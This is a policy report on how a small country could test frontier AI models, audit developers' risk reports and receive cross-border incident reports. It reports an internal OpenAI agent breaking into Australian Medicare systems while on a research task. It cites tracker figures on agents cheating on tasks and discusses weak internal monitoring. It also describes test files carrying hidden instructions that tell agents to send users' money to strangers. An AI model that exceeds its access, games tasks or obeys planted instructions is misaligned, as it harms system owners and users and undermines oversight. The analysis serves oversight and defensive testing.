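Canada, South Korea and Singapore have each chosen a cheaper design. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less than a quarter of AISI's latest top-up. More than half of the Canadian money was for a research programme run by CIFAR, an organisation that funds academics. Such research can produce better methods and train people the government might later hire, but it doesn't by itself give ministers a team that can test a new model in the week before launch.

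South Korea opened its institute the same month inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, and planned for about 30 staff. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. Both arrangements save time because the host already has laboratories, computers and a payroll. But the host may treat the institute as one research group among many and give priority to other work.

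The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, which still has well under half that number. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. Since the AI Office has to enforce a law as well as test models, 100 looks like a modest request.

### A testing body for 20 million people

Suppose Velmark has 20 million people and wants to know what 15, 50 or 150 staff could do. The figures are illustrative, but the British budget gives a rough idea of the cost. If Britain spreads AISI's extra £120 million over three years, that is £40 million a year, or £0.4 million for each of 100 technical staff. AISI has other funding but will probably hire more people, so Velmark might plan on €0.5 million per employee. Perhaps a third of that would go on salary, pension and payroll taxes, and the rest on computing, contractors and secure premises.

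| Staff | Cost a year | Cost per inhabitant | What the body could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | €7.5m | €0.38 | One danger with its own tasks; other laboratories' tests for the rest; the two or three models most used in Velmark |
| 50 | €25m | €1.25 | Three dangers; each major release by Velmark's main suppliers; one person watching test runs at all hours |
| 150 | €75m | €3.75 | All four risks that the EU Code specifies; most leading developers, American and Chinese; research on safeguards |

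The smallest body would cost slightly more each year than Canada's institute did at its launch. It would have ten testers, plus a director, a lawyer, an administrator and two engineers to run the servers. The testers could build and maintain a good hospital range, and use Inspect to run tests that other institutes have shared. They could also examine open-weight models without permission, and AISI estimates that the best of these are only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

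A body with 15 staff, ten of them testers, couldn't safely supervise long runs around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,600 of them, so keeping one person on watch at all times would take between five and six people, over half of the testers. The body would do better to keep its ranges off the internet, install software that halts a run when an agent does something unexpected, and accept that it will underestimate models that use the internet well.

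A body of 50 could staff the watch and still have about 30 people building and running tests. Velmark would also have about 30 technical staff if it matched AISI's in proportion to population, given that the UK has about 69 million people. But matching AISI's ratio shouldn't reassure Velmark much, because a range takes as long to build in a small country as in a large one, and models become too capable for it just as quickly.

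Recruitment would probably limit the largest body before funding did. Even the UK, with a leading AI laboratory in London and more than three times Velmark's population, has needed three years and special pay to hire its team of about 100 specialists. Velmark could recruit from abroad, but it would compete for specialists with AISI as well as the developers.

Velmark should therefore start with 15 people and build the hospital range first. Whether to grow to 50 depends mostly on how early it can get access to models. If developers agreed to provide them a month before launch, the larger body could warn hospitals in time for them to prepare. If Velmark could test models only once they were on sale, many of the extra 35 people would spend their time duplicating findings that AISI or METR was about to publish.

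## Checking developers' risk reports and outside audits

Velmark's team of 15 could test two or three models itself. For every other model, it would depend on the developer's risk report and outside reviews of that report. Reading takes far fewer resources than testing, and one analyst can find the weak points in a long report in a few weeks. The best-documented example is a report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Outside reviewers accepted one of its main conclusions but doubted much of the argument for that conclusion.

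### What developers have to write down

A safety framework is a developer's standing plan. It lists the dangers the company watches for, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards the company must have by then. Signatories of the EU Code use their frameworks to set out capability tiers, estimate when their models will reach the next one, and name who inside the company is responsible. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have a framework and to explain how they use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights, and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

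Signatories of the Code send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which applies the framework to one model. In it, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The report also includes the developer's evaluation results, any reports by independent evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples can reveal a broken test. If three of the five show the model stuck at a login page, for example, a low hacking score is little evidence that the model can't hack.

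Developers usually publish a document called a system card when they release a model. SB 53 makes part of this practice mandatory. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. This definition excludes, for example, bad medical advice that harms thousands of patients one at a time.

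A periodic risk report covers all of a developer's important models as of a given date, including unreleased ones. Anthropic writes these reports under its own policy. The nearest legal equivalent is SB 53's requirement that large developers regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

| Document | Who requires it | Who receives the full text | What a non-EU government can read |
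|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | EU Code, SB 53 | The AI Office | The version published in California, which may have redactions |
| Model Report | EU Code | The AI Office | At most a summary |
| System card | SB 53, for part of the content | Everyone | All of it |
| Summary of internal-use risks | SB 53 | California's emergency services office | Nothing |
| Periodic risk report | The developer's own policy | Reviewers the developer chooses | The redacted public version |

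The EU's confidentiality rules bind the AI Office, not the developer, so a ministry in Velmark could ask the developer for its Model Report before signing a contract. The public documents also carry some legal weight because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer, and a vague statement is hard to prove false.

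### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic's 186-page August report considers the dangers of misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that a model with aims its developers didn't intend is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does. If it had missed such misalignment, Anthropic says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Other claims concern models that misbehave only in certain situations, deliberate tampering, and whether the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong.

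METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

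The reason a risk is low matters because capabilities change faster than the other factors that determine it. In simplified terms, the risk is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that it is misaligned, times the chance that nobody stops it.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Not stopped | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident developer, current model | 2% | 5% | 30% | 0.03% |
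| Sceptical reviewer, current model | 2% | 30% | 60% | 0.36% |
| Confident developer, stronger model | 50% | 5% | 30% | 0.75% |
| Sceptical reviewer, stronger model | 50% | 30% | 60% | 9% |

The developer and the reviewer would both call the current risk low, and a government that read only their conclusions would think they agreed. But for the stronger model, the reviewer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 11, while the developer estimates it at less than 1 in 100.

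A numerical example shows why METR's doubt about detection matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned before testing, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result cuts that chance to about 1%, but if they catch only half, it cuts the chance to 11%. Readers therefore need to know the detection rate to interpret a clean result. A developer can estimate this rate by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and counting how many its tests catch, though naturally misaligned models might be harder to spot.

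METR's most worrying finding for foreign governments concerns monitoring, the systems that track what models do inside the company. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version by the company led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a ministry that studied the published report carefully would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

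Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but when a company can veto publication, outsiders see only the reviews it allows. The review was also late, covering the models of July but appearing on 20 October, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Such a delay most weakens an argument that depends on models being weak.

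### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR had much better access for its next study, published on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and says the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Progress on work that is harder to score may have sped up by more or less than that.

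Anthropic published risk reports in February and August. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the six months between reports now bring as much progress as a year used to.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is credible, because methods for speeding up AI research would be commercially valuable and dangerous in a rival's hands. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer might have read it differently, and foreign governments have no way to check.

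A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones, so it and METR may still disagree about July's models.

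METR had been harsher about the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. One weakness was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version, and published an updated review next to the original. Criticism from a reviewer with no legal power can thus lead a developer to rewrite its case, at least when the developer invited the review.

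### Questions for any risk report

An analyst in Velmark could take these questions to a report by any developer:

- Which models does it cover, and on what date?
- Would the conclusion survive if the next model were much more capable? If it wouldn't, the ministry should treat the report as out of date at the next major release.
- How often would the tests have caught the problem if it had been there?
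- What result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, and did it commit to that before testing?
- Has the company moved a threshold since its last report? Anthropic's August report has updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be improvements, but the analyst should check whether any model passes under the new wording that would have failed under the old.
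- Who outside the company saw the full evidence, and could the company stop them from publishing?
- Does the report deal with the harms that worry Velmark? A company can show that a catastrophe is unlikely without considering what a week's outage would do to a hospital.

If a report leaves several of these questions unanswered, that isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. The ministry can send them to the developer or to someone more likely to get an answer. METR, for example, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

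### Ratings and trackers

A small government may prefer to start from somebody else's comparison of developers. Three of these measure quite different things.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies identify, analyse and treat risks and assign responsibility for them, based largely on their published frameworks. In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and no company was rated better than "weak". The method identifies what is missing from a framework, but a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it with little effect on its score.

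The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more topics, including present harms, governance and plans for controlling much more capable AI. A panel of independent experts grades each company in each area, using evidence the institute collected. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+. Experts can notice things that a checklist misses, but another panel might give different grades. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so a developer can dismiss a bad grade as advocacy. Both this edition and SaferAI's predate every model in METR's reviews.

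Gray Swan, a security startup, tests how AI agents behave instead of reviewing documents. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, records how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Differences as large as the one between Astra and Grok are unlikely to be caused by the method, but small ones are harder to interpret. If each scenario gets the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. A model that cheats in about 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same score, and a hospital would want to know which of the two it was buying. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating was, and developers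 can train their models to do well on any tracker that buyers start to use.

Google's two results show the risk of ranking companies by a single model. A ministry that chose Google because of Gemini 4 Neon's result but then bought the cheaper Flash model would get a product that cheated almost eight times as often.

### The auditors promised at the White House

None of these raters has a right to enter a developer's offices, but six companies have now promised to admit outsiders. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it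 "morally binding". He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a board committee meeting to review compliance.

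Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, so they may spend January with little to audit against. They may then spend the rest of the year checking whether companies meet standards the companies wrote themselves. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls are supposed to monitor models' behavior.

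Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and exclude the biggest risks from the audit. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured established auditors, but the gap she describes is real. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

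### How independent an evaluator can be

METR's relationship with Anthropic shows that independence is difficult even for a non-profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff gained nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, which is an improvement on the terms of the misalignment review.

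*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how others distrust certain evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously. These two complaints conflict, because the concern about social ties implies that evaluators will be too soft on developers, while the concern about effective altruism implies that they will be too alarmed.

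METR's record is evidence against part of the criticism. It published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May, October and November 2026, which a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to do. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. It has no legal right of access to the company and can't order it to fix anything.

### Whether companies should police themselves

Basu describes the Accord as industry self-regulation, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

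The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies know their models better than any legislature does and can change their methods within weeks. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, which favours whoever can update a test fastest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

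The comparison with brokers supports the critics as much as the companies. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join that authority, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The Accord has nothing equivalent, though it refers to possible future laws. If Congress added compulsory membership and a public supervisor, it would answer much of the objection and keep the companies' expertise.

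Foreign governments would still have to ask for the results. None of the commitments on Stan's list requires a company to publish an audit or share it with another state. Faisal reports that communication with the task force will run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. For new contracts, Velmark's health ministry could require the auditor's report, along with details of what the audit covered, what it left out and what other business the auditor has with the company.

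## Learning of incidents that cross borders

Velmark could learn from an auditor's report how a developer controls its models, but it would still need to hear when those controls failed. That news can take months to arrive. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September.

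### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without a public model's usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia.

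OpenAI's agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its own review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

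After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team searched through billions of old training and evaluation runs, and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman didn't mention the breach.

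| Stage | Dates (Canberra time) | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't yet found the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Live monitoring of internal agents |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A reporting deadline |
| The news travels to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A staffed contact point and a rule for passing reports on |

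A reporting deadline could therefore have saved at most 29 of the 92 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI had anything to report. If the deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look very hard. Legislators can address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents, and by counting the deadline from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have discovered the incident.

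### Which duty would have caught it

Most existing laws would not have led anyone to report the breach. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report. Here that was Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach, and no personal data seems to have been involved anyway. Critical-infrastructure laws usually have the same gap, because they require the victim of an attack to report it.

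OpenAI is based in California, where SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the events the law lists count only if they kill or injure someone or amount to a catastrophe. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to the state office. The law lets that office share reports with other American authorities but makes no provision for sharing them with foreign ones.

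EU law might have done more to bring the incident to regulators' attention if the agent had broken into a French portal. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model. But OpenAI could have argued that reading program files was not a serious breach, or relied on the AI Act's exemption for testing.

A reporting duty based on the model's behaviour rather than the damage would have covered the breach much more clearly. It would require a developer to report whenever one of its models, released or not, enters someone else's computer system without permission.

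### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and promised to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such events. It later conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

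The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran a rapid review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which thus helped to judge its own performance. The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but at first held back the report. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks were sound but not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one agency's website.

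Recommendation 3 is close to the duty described above. It calls for the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and mentions no minimum level of harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) treats this as a move toward a mandatory scheme, though "consider" means the government could still decide against one.

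The same day, ministers also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments and third-party evaluations among the other planned requirements. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. This matters because the agent in June wasn't a product on sale there, so a condition on the company could cover it even though a condition only on products would not have.

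Legislation is due in 2027, and nobody has yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

The review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by one's AI model. This could discourage companies from complying with the reporting duty, since a prompt report may give prosecutors evidence against them. Parliament could reduce this conflict by counting a prompt report strongly in the company's favour and making concealment a separate offence.

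### What counts as an incident

Governments that want comparable reports can start from the definitions published in 2024 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't. A serious incident is one that causes graver harm, such as a death.

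The Medicare breach fits the definition of a hazard better than that of an incident, because it is hard to name anyone it harmed. A duty to report serious incidents would not have covered it. But a duty to report every hazard would cover nearly any software fault in a hospital, and the regulator would get more reports than it could handle.

A government can avoid both problems by using two lists. One would contain harms above a set level, whatever the model did. The other would contain events that developers must report even if nobody is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights, or a model entering a system without permission, copying itself to an outside server or switching off its monitoring.

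### Small events and near misses

Reporting rules can fail even in places that have thought hard about them. Gomez and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act. They found that the two laws use different categories of harm, so a company can't reuse one report for both. SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU. They also found that neither regime has a way to add up related events that are individually too small to report, a duty to report near misses, or a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

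SB 53 makes a partial exception for near misses. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the event can count even if nobody is hurt. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the agent's behavior in the Medicare case probably didn't.

Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their twenty jurisdictions and concluded that the lack of a local frontier developer doesn't explain them. California hosts several and has the same gaps. The two studies may not be fully independent, since a Francesca Gomez helped design the survey's codebook, but anyone can check for the gaps in the laws themselves.

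To illustrate the first gap, suppose 120 clinics in Velmark use assistants built on the same model, and a faulty update leads each clinic to give two patients a slightly wrong dose. If clinics must report only events that affect ten or more patients, none of them reports anything, and the health ministry never learns that 240 patients got the wrong dose. The ministry could find the pattern by having clinics log minor events with the model's name and version and submit the log every month. It would then apply the threshold to each model's total. The developer should have a similar duty, because it may receive complaints from customers in many countries.

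Aviation offers a precedent for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI developers could report near misses in quarterly batches, with some protection from fines, and keep urgent reports for events on the two lists. The comparison is imperfect because an airline has little to lose commercially when a pilot admits to misreading an altimeter, while a developer reporting a near miss may be describing a weakness in its main product.

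Irreversible events need the fastest treatment. Stolen model weights may cause no harm for months, but the developer can't get them back, so a government gains nothing by waiting to see how bad the harm is.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers four subjects, including incident reporting. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision on each subject, but only five have more than one on each. Like most AI duties in the survey, incident reporting runs mostly through channels set up under older laws, so it falls on supervised firms and online platforms. A bank, for example, might well have to report an AI failure. In June, the only organisation with a record of what OpenAI's agent had done was OpenAI itself, which was neither a bank nor a platform.

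For closed models, the main duty to report incidents belongs with the developer, and it has to cover models in training. Businesses that use a model need a separate duty, because they see harm to customers that the developer doesn't. For open-weight models, a government has to rely on operators, victims and the security firms that investigate break-ins.

Reporting incidents in two stages, with a prompt notice first and the details later, would remove the main excuse for delay. OpenAI says it wanted to give Australian agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data and lets them supply the details later. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had to write to the Australian government by 15 August, 26 days before it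 did.

Where a report is sent matters almost as much as its deadline. Services Australia has a security operations centre that runs around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A government can publish a single address for urgent AI reports, have its cyber agency staff it at all hours, and give it to every frontier developer in advance. This would cost far less than a new regulator. The agency's reporting form would need to include whether an AI agent was involved and which model it ran on. The agency would also need a rule to forward these reports to the data protection authority or the AI institute within a day.

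### Staff who speak up

If a company stays silent about an incident, its employees may be the only people who know of it. For at least 29 days, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the breach and the Australian government didn't. SB 53 protects certain employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to foreign governments, and a break-in that injured nobody would probably not have been serious enough to qualify. An engineer who wrote to the Australian government in August could therefore have lost her job without clear protection under that law.

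Australia can accept anonymous reports from employees of a Californian company, keep the source's name out of any questions it puts to the company, and make retaliation a ground for penalties against the company's Australian business. It can't stop the company from dismissing an employee in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office already takes reports from whistleblowers, though an American employee would still rely mostly on American law for protection.

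### Reading the counts

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor shows a sharper increase in reports since January 2025. Schwab and colleagues cite both as signs of an upward trend, but not as a complete record.

Better reporting alone could produce such a rise. If 2,000 incidents happened in each year and outsiders noticed 11.7% of them in 2024 and 18.1% in 2025, the database would show almost exactly these figures. Journalists now write more about AI, and victims are more likely to suspect it when something goes wrong. People also use AI more. If use tripled while incidents rose by 55%, the rate per use would have fallen by about half, even though total harm had grown.

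OpenAI's disclosures have the same weakness. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These are separate from the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. A chart of the cases by publication date would show a sudden outbreak in the autumn, months after most of them happened. The count also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its old runs. A developer that never searched would have nothing to publish and would look safer. It is also unclear what counts as a single incident, since the Australian case could be counted as one or four.

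A government can get more from these numbers by recording two dates for each incident: when it happened and when somebody found it. If the gap between them shrinks, detection is improving, which probably explains some of the rise in the count. The government can also separately track events that are hard to miss, such as a hospital losing its systems for a day. A rise in those would be much harder to attribute to better reporting. Before comparing developers, it should ask them how many runs they searched and what they were searching for.

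## Sharing the work of oversight between states

If twenty governments jointly ask OpenAI how thoroughly it searched its old runs, the company will find it harder to refuse than if they ask separately, when it can ignore most of them. It also has to write only one answer. Sharing also makes much of the other work of oversight cheaper. For example, once one country has built a hospital cyber range, a second can copy it for almost nothing.

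The EU pools more of its oversight than any other group of states, since its 27 members share one AI Office with legal powers over developers. Arrangements between other states are nearly all voluntary, and none of those described below gives a member the right to test a model or read a developer's records.

### What states can share and what they keep back

Test suites are software, so they are easy to copy and share, but some of the tasks in them are sensitive. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method. The institute would still withhold datasets on weapons and hacking, and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

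Scientific review is also easy to share, since most of the evidence is public and one panel can read it for everybody. Incident alerts are easy to send, but they only help countries that have people to act on them. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

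Institutes can lend each other staff, though one with ten testers will hesitate to do so. Access to models is harder to share, because a developer that lets one institute test an unreleased model will usually insist on confidentiality, so the institute can't invite its partners in. Governments also have secrets that limit what they can share. For example, a cyber range that copies a real hospital's network would show an attacker where the hospital is weak.

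Countries also want different things tested. Kenya learns little about scams in Kiswahili from a fraud test in English, and a country with no nuclear plants won't pay to test whether a model can help attack them.

### The international network and its joint tests

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, which founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports the change of name, which came with a renewed emphasis on testing methods and the choice of Britain as coordinator. The new name is accurate, because members compare ways of measuring models and don't rule on whether a model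 is safe enough to release. Members don't have to accept each other's results.

The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They found that the strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of the model they used as an automatic judge.

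*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which dealt with agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

Singapore's strand had 79 tasks on each of its two dangers. The institutes adapted most of the tasks from public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Other members translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including French and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the tests on two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one. If every task ran in every language on both models, there were 158 × 9 × 2 = 2,844 runs, or 316 per language. One institute's native speakers could manage to read that many. An institute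 working alone would have had to find speakers of all nine languages.

The scoring depended on the task. When a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent passed only if it refused outright. Other tasks were harmless but involved a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it obeyed the instruction or refused the whole task. An agent that refused everything would therefore pass all the harmful requests and fail all the other tasks, so a single average could make a useless agent look fairly safe.

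Two more models, one of which officially supported only English, acted as judges, and people checked their verdicts. The institutes measured how often a judge and a person disagreed about whether the agent had passed. If people passed an agent on 60% of tasks and the judge disagreed with them on 20% of all tasks, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the direction of its mistakes. An institute with no Telugu speakers would have only the judge's pass rate.

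The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent made a payment. This made the test less realistic, but it also meant the test couldn't harm outsiders. A year later, AISI's agents had access to the live internet and nearly did cause such harm.

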